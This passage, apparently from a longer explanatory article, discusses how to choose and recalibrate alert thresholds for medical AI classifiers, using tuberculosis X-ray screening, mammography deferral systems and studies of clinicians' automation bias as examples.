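A hospital's alerts can also change while its patients and threshold stay the same, because something else has changed the scores. Nguyen and colleagues list the type of X-ray device, the way staff take the image and the image quality as sources of variation. Software updates are a particular risk, because a new version may look the same to users but score on a different scale.

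Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, report that 1,816 people with a CAD4TB score of at least 32 gave sputum in a Manila screening programme, and 333 of them had tuberculosis. Suppose an update lowered every score by 8 points but the threshold stayed at 32. Only people who used to score 40 or more would then reach it. The laboratory would do 1,255 tests and find 314 cases, so 19 people with tuberculosis would not be tested. If a new X-ray machine raised every score by 4 points instead, the laboratory would do 402 extra tests and find seven more cases.

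These shifts are invented, and a real one would probably vary between images. But the Manila team had reason to worry, because experts told them before the launch that version 7 of CAD4TB would probably need a lower screening threshold than version 6.

### Too few cases

Suppose a clinic has 20 confirmed cases and chooses the highest threshold that catches 18 of them, for an apparent recall of 90%. On new patients from the same population, a threshold chosen this way catches 86% of cases on average, and its true recall could easily be from 68% to 97%. The third-lowest score among the 20 cases sets the threshold, so one unusual patient can move it a long way.

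With 138 cases, the likely range narrows to about 84–94%. WHO's April 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds*, recommends this number for a product with an expected recall of 90%, and 323 cases if the expected recall is 70%. Both numbers are chosen to give a margin of five percentage points either way.

To find 138 people with tuberculosis, a programme has to screen 690 people if 20% have the disease, 6,900 if 2% do, and 27,600 if 0.5% do. A local study is therefore often hardest to afford where a threshold chosen elsewhere is most doubtful.

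### WHO's calibration toolkit

Under the toolkit, a programme first defines where it will use the software and on whom. A city hospital and a screening campaign for miners may need separate studies. The programme then recruits people aged 15 and over who are representative of that population. Everyone gets an X-ray and a score, and gives sputum whatever the score.

To set its threshold, a programme can recruit people as they arrive, which gives the most representative sample, or use existing records of people with and without tuberculosis. Records are cheaper, but it's hard to make sure they resemble the people the programme will screen. Hospital records, for example, contain too many advanced cases to set a threshold for screening a neighbourhood.

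Staff upload the scores and test results to an online tool and enter the population size, the prevalence and the price of a test. The tool calculates recall, specificity, missed cases and total cost for every possible threshold. The programme then chooses a threshold that fits its aims and budget.

The toolkit's hypothetical prison example shows why cost per case should not determine the threshold. At a threshold of 10, testing costs $1.83 million, or $614 per case found, and the programme misses 14 of about 3,000 people with tuberculosis. At a threshold of 99, the cost per case found drops to $327, but the programme misses 93% of cases. The toolkit also warns that the cost of a missed case is harder to estimate than the cost of a test.

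Sputum tests for a full study of 6,900 people would cost about $90,000 at the toolkit's assumed price of $13 per test, excluding staff costs. Carnimeo and colleagues considered a full study the most rigorous approach but impractical for some programmes, and tried a simpler one.

### How a team in Manila set its threshold

The team worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, and its research centre Epicentre. Their X-ray truck served Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila. People gave sputum if their CAD4TB score was above the threshold or if they had symptoms such as a cough lasting two weeks.

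Before the software arrived, radiologists in the truck had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through CAD4TB and ranked the scores. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so at a threshold of 27 the software would have referred about as many people as the radiologists did. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

This is a quick way to avoid overloading the laboratory, and the team thought staff would accept the software more readily if it didn't disrupt their work. Matching referral rates is only weak evidence of accuracy, though, because the software and the radiologists could each refer 35% of people and disagree about which ones.

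The team then raised the threshold twice:

| Threshold | People screened | Referred because of their score | Positive among those tested | Cases per 100 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (first two weeks) | 88 | 37.5% | 2 of 32 (6.2%) | 2.3 |
| 28 (until July 2023) | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 of 2,585 (15.2%) | 4.9 |
| 32 (July to October 2023) | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 of 1,377 (17.4%) | 4.2 |

They raised the threshold from 25 to 28 because the laboratory could not keep up with referrals. The evidence for the change was thin, since a threshold of 28 would have referred 29 of the 88 people instead of 33. With so few people, the true referral rate at 25 could have been anywhere from about 27% to 48%. But the change was easy to reverse, and referrals stayed at 32–34% over the following months.

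Before raising the threshold to 32, the team checked how common tuberculosis was in each narrow band of scores. Among people scoring 28 to 31, 7 of 473 (1.5%) tested positive, compared with 12 of 347 (3.5%) among those scoring 32 to 35. This check was sensible because people scoring 28 to 31 would no longer be tested under the new threshold.

The same records show what each step down from the manufacturer's threshold of 60 would bring:

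| Change in threshold | Extra tests | Extra cases found | Tests per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 50 | 215 | 39 | 6 |
| 50 to 40 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| 40 to 32 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| 32 to 28 | 402 | 7 | 57 |

At a threshold of 60, the programme would have missed 88 (26%) of the 340 cases it found at 28. The 15.5% given in the paper's discussion covers only the step from 50 to 60. The default is uncertain, since Scott and colleagues give the developer's threshold for the same version as 50, but both 50 and 60 would have been poor choices in Tondo.

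The effect of the final change, raising the threshold from 28 to 32, is less clear. Based on the earlier records, it should have lost 2% of cases and lowered the yield from 4.9 to 4.8 per 100 people screened, but the yield fell to 4.2. Referrals also fell further than expected, to 24.7% instead of about 27%. The people who came to the truck after July may have been healthier, and chance may have contributed. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations from the effect of the threshold.

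### What the staff thought

The researchers interviewed ten health workers who used the software and five people who planned or oversaw the programme. Users knew that studies had found the software as good as human readers, but they lost confidence when its result for an individual X-ray differed from a radiologist's. One put their confidence at 70 out of 100, because some X-rays that the software marked negative clearly showed something. Another was glad that a radiologist could overrule the software and refer the patient anyway.

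Carnimeo and colleagues report that staff at first resisted raising the threshold, but the test results for each band of scores persuaded them that few cases would be lost. Several staff described a "sweet spot" that depended on how many people came and how many test machines were working. They also accepted that any screening method misses some people, who would probably return later because of their symptoms.

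The interviews show that staff grew more comfortable with using data to adjust the threshold. They ended in April 2023, almost three months before the threshold went up to 32, so they don't cover what staff thought of that final setting.

### Testing capacity as a limit

The laboratory in Manila could take at most 30 referrals a day from the software, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day. The highest alert rate it could sustain was therefore:

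maximum alert rate = tests available per day / people screened per day = 30 / 87, or about 35%

The laboratory's capacity sets a lower limit on the threshold. If the threshold is set below that limit, samples pile up and results arrive late. Some people in Tondo stay only as long as they have work at the port, so a late result may never reach them. A threshold that is too low can therefore reduce the number of people who get treated, even though the software flags more people.

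The share of people the laboratory can test depends on how many people come and how many machines are working. If only 60 people came, the laboratory could test half of them, but if a machine broke, it could test a smaller share. Spending can also raise this limit, as when the programme bought two more test machines and hired technicians to run them.

Capacity explains the first threshold increase in Manila but not the second, because referrals were already below the 35% limit at a threshold of 28. Moving to 32 saved 402 tests, worth about $5,200 at the toolkit's price, and probably missed seven people with an infectious disease, a saving of roughly $750 per missed case. Scott and colleagues estimate that a software-guided programme in South Africa would spend $2,207 to $3,745 for each person it diagnosed and started on treatment, so $750 does not seem excessive for finding one more case.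 A programme with spare tests should have a better reason than efficiency for missing those cases.

### The cases nobody looks for

The estimate of seven missed cases, like the 26% for the manufacturer's threshold, includes only people whom the programme tested. In Manila, people below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms, so those with tuberculosis who had low scores and no symptoms were not counted as missed cases.

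Verification bias arises when the classifier's own result influences who gets the confirmatory test. It makes recall look too high, because undiscovered cases are missing from the total, and specificity look too low, because most healthy people with low scores are missing as well. Carnimeo and colleagues report a recall of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising a threshold cannot find more cases in the same group of people, so neither figure is a safe estimate of the share of all cases found.

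A study in Uganda reduced the problem by testing people with much lower scores than usual. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people with qXR, which gives scores from 0 to 1. They started at the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, then lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later. Of the 7,219 people with a valid sputum result, 382 tested positive, and 55 of those had scores below 0.5, so the manufacturer's threshold would have missed them.

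That still left 43,886 people with scores below 0.1, who were not asked for a sputum sample. If 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, the threshold of 0.1 missed about 44 cases and caught roughly 90% of the total. If 0.3% did, it missed about 132 and caught only 74%. Sung and colleagues consider 0.1% more likely, based on another Ugandan study that tested everyone. The 0.3% figure is the estimated national prevalence.

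The assumption matters as much for the manufacturer's threshold. The first column below follows from the published counts of people who gave sputum, and the others are the researchers' estimates:

| At a threshold of 0.5 | Tested people only | Everyone, if 0.1% of low scorers have tuberculosis | Everyone, if 0.3% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86% | 79% | 66% |
| Specificity | 66% | 95% | 95% |

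A programme that counted only its tested patients would estimate that it was missing one case in seven, when it might be missing one in three. It would also greatly overestimate how many healthy people the software flags. For the same reason, the 45% specificity that Scott and colleagues reported at a threshold of 5 is probably too low for a whole neighbourhood. They drew their comparison group from people who had already screened positive for symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray.

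Testing everyone, as the toolkit recommends, removes this bias. Testing a random sample of people with low scores and scaling up the result requires fewer tests, but the sample has to be large because cases are rare in this group. Among 3,000 low scorers, a case rate of 0.1% would mean three cases, and a rate of 0.3% would mean nine.

### What to measure before moving a threshold

A clinic can easily collect some of the information it needs to choose a threshold. If it records the scores of everyone it screens for a few weeks, it can calculate the alert rate at each possible threshold without knowing any diagnoses. It can sustain any threshold whose alert rate is no higher than the number of available tests divided by the number of people screened.

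The clinic then needs confirmed results, above all for people with scores between the old and new thresholds, since only their care will change. Raising a threshold is easier to study than lowering it, because the clinic already tests the people it would stop flagging. Before lowering a threshold, it has to test people it currently sends home. To estimate recall, it also needs results from a sample of people who score below both thresholds, and enough cases for a reliable estimate.

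The clinic should also find out why the old threshold no longer works. If alerts jumped on the day of a software update, the update is probably the cause. Running stored X-rays through both versions will show how far the scores have moved, and if the clinic knows which of those patients had tuberculosis, it can choose a new threshold straight away. The toolkit's model consent form asks participants to let researchers reuse their X-rays after updates for this purpose. If the alert rate has drifted slowly, a change in the patients is more likely, and stored X-rays will not help.

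### When to recalibrate the scores

A clinic can recalibrate the scores instead of moving the threshold. Recalibration converts the scores into probabilities that are accurate for the clinic's own patients. The clinic then applies the threshold that follows from how harmful it judges a false positive to be relative to a false negative.

If only prevalence has changed and the scores were calibrated before, the conversion is simple:

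new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new clinic / odds of disease in the old clinic)

Take a patient whose X-ray gives a calibrated tuberculosis risk of 10% in a clinic where 15% of patients have the disease. In a neighbourhood where 1% have it, the same X-ray means a risk of about 0.6%. This correction multiplies the patient's odds of disease (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) by the ratio of the new population's odds to the old one's. A programme that kept a 10% threshold without correcting the scores would act as if a miss were as bad as 157 false alarms, when it had intended 9. If the disease is also milder or the equipment is different, this correction is not enough, and the clinic has to use local test results to fit a new conversion from scores to risks.

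As long as a higher score still means a higher probability, recalibrating the scores and moving the threshold can flag the same people, so recalibration has no advantage for a single alert in a single population. Recalibration is better when clinicians see the score itself and might read 0.9 as a 90% risk. In Uganda, only 24% of people who scored 0.9 or more tested positive.

Separate thresholds also help when the same score corresponds to a different chance of a positive test in different groups. Sung and colleagues estimated that the score corresponding to a 2% chance, or 50 tests per case, was 0.47 for men under 40 but 0.89 for women of 40 and over. Using separate thresholds for four groups of age and sex raised recall from 75.0% to 76.9% with no loss of specificity. The gain is small and the evidence for it is borderline, but age and sex are easy to record.

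Neither repair helps if the software is worse at telling sick people from healthy ones in the new clinic. In South Africa, the area under the ROC curve for CAD4TB was 0.85 in people without HIV and 0.76 in people with it. Worodria and colleagues also found that separate thresholds did not solve the problem for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, or people who had had tuberculosis before. In the early analysis, a threshold low enough to find 90% of cases among people with HIV gave CAD4TB a specificity of only 46%. A clinic with many such patients may do better to offer them the sputum test whatever their score.

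## When are two thresholds better than one?

A single threshold puts a patient who scores just above it in the same group as one who almost certainly has the disease. With two thresholds, the software rules out patients below the lower one, acts on those above the upper one, and sends everyone in between to a person or a further test. This is worth doing if a review is a small burden compared with the harm of a mistake, and if the review is more accurate than the software for the patients in the middle.

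### Where the two limits come from

As in the single-threshold rule, dismissing a patient whose probability of disease is p costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and acting costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). If a review costs r and always settles the case correctly, comparing r with each of these gives the two limits:

dismiss below r / (cost of a miss)

act above 1 − r / (cost of a false alarm)

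If a miss has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.2, the two thresholds are 2% and 80%. A single threshold would be 1/11, or about 9%. As the loss from a review rises, the two thresholds move towards this value and meet there when the loss reaches 0.91. Above 0.91, one threshold is better.

The next table applies both rules to 1,000 invented patients in four risk groups:

| Risk | Patients | Cases | Cost with one threshold | Cost with two thresholds |
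|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 70 (dismiss) | 70 (dismiss) |
| 5% | 160 | 8 | 80 (dismiss) | 32 (review) |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 (act) | 20 (review) |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 4 (act) | 4 (act) |
| Total | 1,000 | 81 | 224 | 126 |

The 260 reviews find eight more cases and prevent 70 false alarms.

Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the band. If the reviewer has a known recall and specificity, the limits become:

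lower limit = (r + (1 − specificity) × false alarm cost) / (recall × miss cost + (1 − specificity) × false alarm cost)

upper limit = (specificity × false alarm cost − r) / (specificity × false alarm cost + (1 − recall) × miss cost)

If the reviewer has 90% recall and 90% specificity, the band in the example shrinks from 2–80% to 3.3–37%. The upper limit drops so far because a fallible reviewer sends home some sick patients whom the software would have acted on. The total cost rises from 126 to 186, which is still below the 224 for a single threshold. If the reviewer's recall were only 80%, reviewing the same 260 patients would bring the total to 224, the same as with one threshold.

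A hospital should measure how well its reviewers do on the cases between the two thresholds, rather than on all cases, because those cases are often hard for people too.

### CoDoC

CoDoC is the best-known attempt to learn the band from data. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, mainly at Google and DeepMind, described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022) and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. They designed it to work with a finished product that a hospital can't modify. CoDoC needs only the product's score for each past patient, the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis.

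CoDoC uses these records to estimate, at each score, whether the product or the clinician is more likely to be right. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much a gain in recall counts relative to a gain in specificity. CoDoC defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician has the advantage, and the clinician reads the image as usual, without AI. It also smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, because with few cases many pairs of limits fit the past data equally well. The smoothing made little difference in large datasets but helped in a small one.

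The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. CoDoC deferred to the usual British procedure of double reading, with arbitration if the readers disagree:

| | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
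| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The setting for fewer false alarms would have reduced the number of healthy women called back by about 200 and the human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the published specificities imply about 20%. The other setting would have found about 14 more cancers than the usual procedure, with around 18 extra false alarms for each additional cancer.

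CoDoC also raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% in an American dataset without lowering recall, though the test set contained only about 30 cancers. The results for tuberculosis were mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial products on X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, using half for training and half for testing. For three products, deferral raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but required one human reading for every three or four people.

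Deferral didn't help with the two most accurate products. Even when the researchers let the method train on the test data and choose up to ten separate bands of scores, it barely improved on the software alone. Radiologists were so much less accurate than these products that there was almost no range of scores where asking them was worthwhile.

### Later tests of deferral

All of these results came from old records. Dvijotham and colleagues combined verdicts that clinicians had already given, so they had to assume that clinicians would read a deferred case like any other.

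In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. Each diagnosed and treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, three without AI and six with it. The AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw every score. For the other group, the AI withheld the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

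For the conditions where the AI was likely to be wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. Withholding the scores (a deferral) raised accuracy, but not back to 62%. Clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI, even though they had all confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient was ill. This increase was largest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

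The reviewer's recall has a large effect on the upper threshold, and a hospital that estimates that recall from ordinary practice may send too many high-risk patients to review. The experiment used written cases, and the AI withheld some scores while showing others for the same patient, so the effect seen there may be smaller when a whole X-ray goes to a radiologist.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. Choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist for each case gave 92.0% accuracy, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred. On two larger datasets, deferral without the third option beat both the AI and the radiologists, but the researchers had simulated the AI's answers.

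The 97.5% is weaker evidence for a middle band than it looks. The program that assigned the cases did just as well when given only the type of finding as when also given the AI's output. Much of the gain may therefore come from assigning each type of finding to whichever reader is best at it, which doesn't require identifying doubtful patients. The researchers also pooled the radiologists' readings, so no individual radiologist achieved these results.

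Deferral also depends on the classifier giving low or high scores to the right cases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on AI models that interpret medical images and text, summarises recent evidence that models rarely abstain when abstaining matters clinically.

### Deciding or deferring on donated kidneys

A recent system for allocating kidneys defines its middle band differently. In the United States, the organisations that place kidneys from deceased donors offer them to patients in order of priority, and nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. When a kidney looks hard to place, the organisations can offer it out of order, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

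Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, estimated the probability that someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They counted leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue as twice as bad as removing a kidney unnecessarily. With that weighting, a kidney should leave the queue if its probability of early acceptance is below two thirds.

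The system acts only if the whole 99% confidence interval for that probability is on one side of two thirds. For example, one group of kidneys had an interval of 50–66%, so the recommendation was to leave the queue. Another had an interval of 49–71%, so the model abstained. Two simple models assess each kidney, and the system defers if both abstain or they contradict each other. It decided 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the rest.

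This band reflects doubt about the estimate rather than the cost of a review. More data would narrow the intervals and shrink the band towards a single threshold, but the outcome for a kidney with a 65% chance would be just as uncertain. If a perfect review had a tenth of the cost of leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue, then under the cost formulas, every kidney between 20% and 90% would go to review. No such review exists, because whether a kidney will be hard to place depends on how transplant teams respond to future offers, so a narrow band is reasonable here.

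It's less clear that the system defers the right kidneys. When only one model was confident, the system followed that model and was right for just 57–61% of those kidneys. A more complex model, standing in for the human reviewer, was right for about 65% of them and for 70% of the deferred ones. The system was therefore deciding some of the hardest cases without review. Deferring these kidneys too would raise the share sent to review to about 21%.

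The system's average decision cost was 9.1% higher than if the complex model had made every decision. Its advantage is that people can read its 113 rules and object to them, which is much less work than checking every kidney. No transplant staff took part as reviewers, so the study can't show whether they would do better on the 6.5%.

### Showing "possible" and "likely"

Software can also use several thresholds to show a graded alert, such as "possible" or "likely", instead of a single alarm, and leave the decision to the clinician. This gives clinicians more information, but experiments have not found that it reliably makes them more accurate.

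Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, asked 115 students to look for abnormal cells in simulated samples. Some had an aid that always answered "normal" or "abnormal". Others had one that gave no verdict on doubtful samples. The aids were equally good at telling the samples apart and differed only in the width of the middle band. The last column, calculated from the aids' design, shows how often each would have been right if it had been forced to answer:

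| Samples with a verdict | Accuracy of those verdicts | Accuracy if forced to answer the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | – |
| 82% | 90% | 59% |
| 64% | 94% | 67% |
| 47% | 96% | 73% |

A wider band between the two thresholds makes the aid's remaining verdicts more accurate, but it also leaves people to judge more samples that the aid would have judged correctly. All the aids helped, but the graded ones did not do significantly better than the simple one. With 23 students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

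In *Do we really need more stages?*, an experiment from the Technical University of Berlin, participants monitored a simulated chemical plant while doing another task. A four-level alarm helped them distinguish real problems from false ones better than a single low-threshold alarm did, but a three-level alarm did not. A single high-threshold alarm did best and led to the fewest missed problems, although the alarm itself missed more of them. Participants acted on it every time, while most of those with the four-level alarm ignored its weakest warning. Participants could not check whether an alarm was correct, whereas a radiologist can look at the X-ray.

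Changing how the software expresses its confidence doesn't seem to help much either. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tried numbers, words and graphics with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Participants did about equally well with every format, but much worse than they could have done by efficiently combining the aid's judgement with their own.

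Softer wording may even do harm. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 students who were not trained readers searched mammograms for added cancers. They distinguished cancers from normal tissue better when the software's message was "Cancer Present" than when it was "Cancer Likely". They missed the fewest cancers when the definite message appeared only on suspicious images. However, more than four in five of the software's positive messages were wrong, so even "likely" overstated the chance of cancer. The definite wording also made participants depend more on the software. The experiment compared two wordings of one alert and did not test a true graded alert.

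Graded alerts make most sense when each level leads to a different action. For example, a "likely" alert might mean calling the doctor at once, and a "possible" alert might mean repeating a blood test. If both levels lead to the same review, the extra label is one more thing for the clinician to interpret.

### When the middle band is too large

The formulas for the two limits assume that a reviewer is always available. In the invented group, the middle band contains 260 of 1,000 patients. If staff can review only 100, they should start with the patients for whom a correct review saves the most. Patients with a 30% risk, for whom it saves 0.5 each, therefore come before those with a 5% risk, for whom it saves 0.3. Raising the assumed cost of a review from 0.2 to 0.6 has the same effect, because it narrows the band to 6–40%, which excludes the patients with a 5% risk.

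Staff shortages make this a practical problem. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, conclude from a review of studies that using AI to triage mammograms consistently halves radiologists' workload, whereas replacing the second reader may just move the work to arbitration. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) points out that unnecessary deferrals can also delay care. It separates asking for missing information from handing the case to a clinician. This distinction is useful because a missing test result may settle a case that a second opinion can't.

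### The patients nobody checks

Letting software dismiss patients without a human check saves the most work, and the best evidence on how much harm this could do comes from German breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Vara's software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prompted radiologists to look again if they had found nothing. It left the rest unclassified, and radiologists still read every scan.

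In the group where at least one radiologist used the software, it tagged 154,891 scans "normal". Radiologists called back 1,905 of the women with these scans and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 women called back and every 7,700 scans. If nobody had read the tagged scans, the cancer detection rate would have been an estimated 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. The share of women called back would have been 15% lower than without AI.

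That is a strong case for letting the software dismiss these scans, but the 20 cancers are only the ones that radiologists found. When neither radiologist used the software, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 scans that it would have tagged as normal, or about one in 4,300. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of scans may have differed. But radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less carefully, in which case the software missed more than 20 cancers. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

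A random check of the dismissed scans would have to be very large, as with low scorers in tuberculosis screening. At the German rates, 10,000 dismissed scans would contain only one or two cancers that radiologists could find.

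## How does the threshold change what clinicians do?

A radiologist can dismiss an alert, or find a disease that the software did not flag. Both responses may change when the threshold does, so the best threshold for the software alone may not be the best one for the software and the clinician together. For patients who have the disease, the combined result is:

combined recall = recall × share of flagged cases the clinician acts on + (1 − recall) × share of unflagged cases the clinician finds

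Suppose a classifier finds 88 of 100 cases at a high threshold. Clinicians act on 95% of those and spot half of the other 12 themselves, so about 90 patients get treatment. At a lower threshold the classifier finds 95 cases, but it also raises so many false alarms that clinicians act on only 80% of those 95. They spot two of the other five themselves, so 78 patients get treatment even though the classifier found seven more cases. With these invented numbers, a fall from 95% to 92% in the share of flagged cases that clinicians act on would be enough to cancel the benefit of the lower threshold.

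Clinicians also reject some false alarms. If they do so quickly and reliably, a hospital can set a lower threshold than it would based on the software's figures alone.

### Compliance and reliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. He separated the two because they should respond to different errors. A low threshold produces false alarms, and people learn to ignore alerts or answer them slowly, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. If the threshold is high, the system misses more cases, which should make people less willing to assume that all is well without an alert.

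Relying on the absence of an alert frees clinicians' attention for other work, which is useful if the system is right. If it should have raised an alert, this reliance can lead to automation bias, which covers both following a wrong output and missing a case because the system missed it.

Compliance (acting on alarms) and reliance (trusting the system when it is silent) are not fully independent. In Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), 72 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images with an imperfect aid, and could look again for a small penalty. When the researchers described the task as cancer screening, students whose aid gave many false alarms often checked both its alarms and its silences. Those whose aid missed many targets mainly checked its silences. Earlier experiments had also found that false alarms reduce reliance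 as well as compliance, perhaps because people stop trusting the system altogether. Lowering the threshold therefore makes silences more often right, but doesn't guarantee that people will trust them more.

Clinicians see far more false alarms than misses. A radiologist might read 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 30 of which show a cancer. Software with 90% recall leaves three of those cancers unflagged, and software with 70% recall leaves nine. The radiologist would notice a change in the number of false alarms within a day, but would struggle to notice six more unflagged cancers a year, especially since some are discovered only years later.

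### When the software misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured how experienced readers perform when AI fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial product that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The median detection rate for these cancers was 71% (ten of the 14) without AI and 39% (between five and six) with it.

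Eye-tracking showed that readers searched these images slightly less actively, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That is a small change for such a large drop in recall, so readers may also have seen some of the cancers but dismissed them as harmless because the software had not marked them.

On 14 healthy women's mammograms that the software wrongly marked, readers' median specificity unexpectedly rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such mammogram, with marks scoring 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman without AI, but only two would have with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

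Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should set thresholds to minimise misses, since readers can dismiss false prompts. They add that this should not increase the number of prompts, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more prompts, so only a better classifier can meet both goals.

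The effect may not be the same size in ordinary screening. Nearly a quarter of the test cases were cancers that the software had missed, and the readers had little experience with AI, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The two results are compatible, because concentrating on the areas the software marks helps when it marks the right place and harms when it doesn't.

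An older experiment found a similar effect with much less accurate software. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 British readers 60 cases with the marks of a product called R2 ImageChecker. Another 19 read the same cases without marks. The table gives the share of readings in which the reader called a woman with cancer back:

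| What the software had done | Read with its marks | Read without them |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the groups, and those with the software did somewhat worse even on the cancers it had marked, so part of the gap is probably due to differences between the readers. But such differences do not easily explain why the gap is 25 percentage points for cancers with no marks and 9 for correctly marked ones. The gap also persisted when the researchers left out six cancers that were probably invisible on the mammograms.

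Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of marks swayed readers because the software gave so many false alarms. In earlier evaluations it had placed about two marks on every case, so a case with none looked unusually clean. A low threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked, but it may make readers more likely to overlook those that remain.

The readers had learned what to expect from earlier sessions, in which the software missed roughly a third of the cancers. In this session it missed two thirds. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the share of missed cancers was unchanged, and five found the prompts more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. A department that raises its threshold should expect staff to welcome the reduction in prompts, and they may continue to trust the software as much as before when it leaves an image unmarked.

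A common suggestion is that radiologists form their own opinion before opening the AI's output. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest protection available. The advice is sensible, but the researchers had given the readers in Alberdi's study much the same instruction, and it evidently wasn't enough.

### Do false prompts make people miss more?

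Two experiments seem to give opposite answers. Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, asked seven radiologists to read 209 mammogram images under five conditions. One had no prompts. The other four combined a high or low recall with a high or low number of false prompts. The last column is a rough calculation from the number of lesions and images:

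| Lesions prompted | False prompts per image | Prompts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | about 45% |
| 90% | 2.0 | about 17% |
| 50% | 0.5 | about 31% |
| 50% | 2.0 | about 10% |

The best prompts made the radiologists more accurate than they were without prompts. As the prompts got worse, the radiologists performed worse and missed more lesions in areas without a prompt.

False prompts alone may not explain the increase in misses, because the prompts' recall and specificity were both reduced. The result therefore doesn't prove that false prompts distract readers from cancers elsewhere, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Only the comparison between the second and third rows resembles a change of threshold, which would improve either recall or specificity and worsen the other. Going from the first row to the last is like replacing a good classifier with a bad one.

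Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), came much closer to testing the threshold itself. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. An alert helped them, and it was right about 75% of the time in each of two experiments. Per 80 aircraft, it had 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second, which used 12 new pilots.

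The pilots did better when the alert gave more false alarms. Their ability to tell dangerous aircraft from harmless ones, measured as d′, was 3.38 instead of 1.89. If they made both kinds of error equally often, that is equivalent to judging 95% of aircraft correctly instead of 83%. Their error on the joystick task also fell by about 11%, presumably because they didn't have to keep checking the traffic display when the alert was silent.

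Several differences could reconcile the two results:

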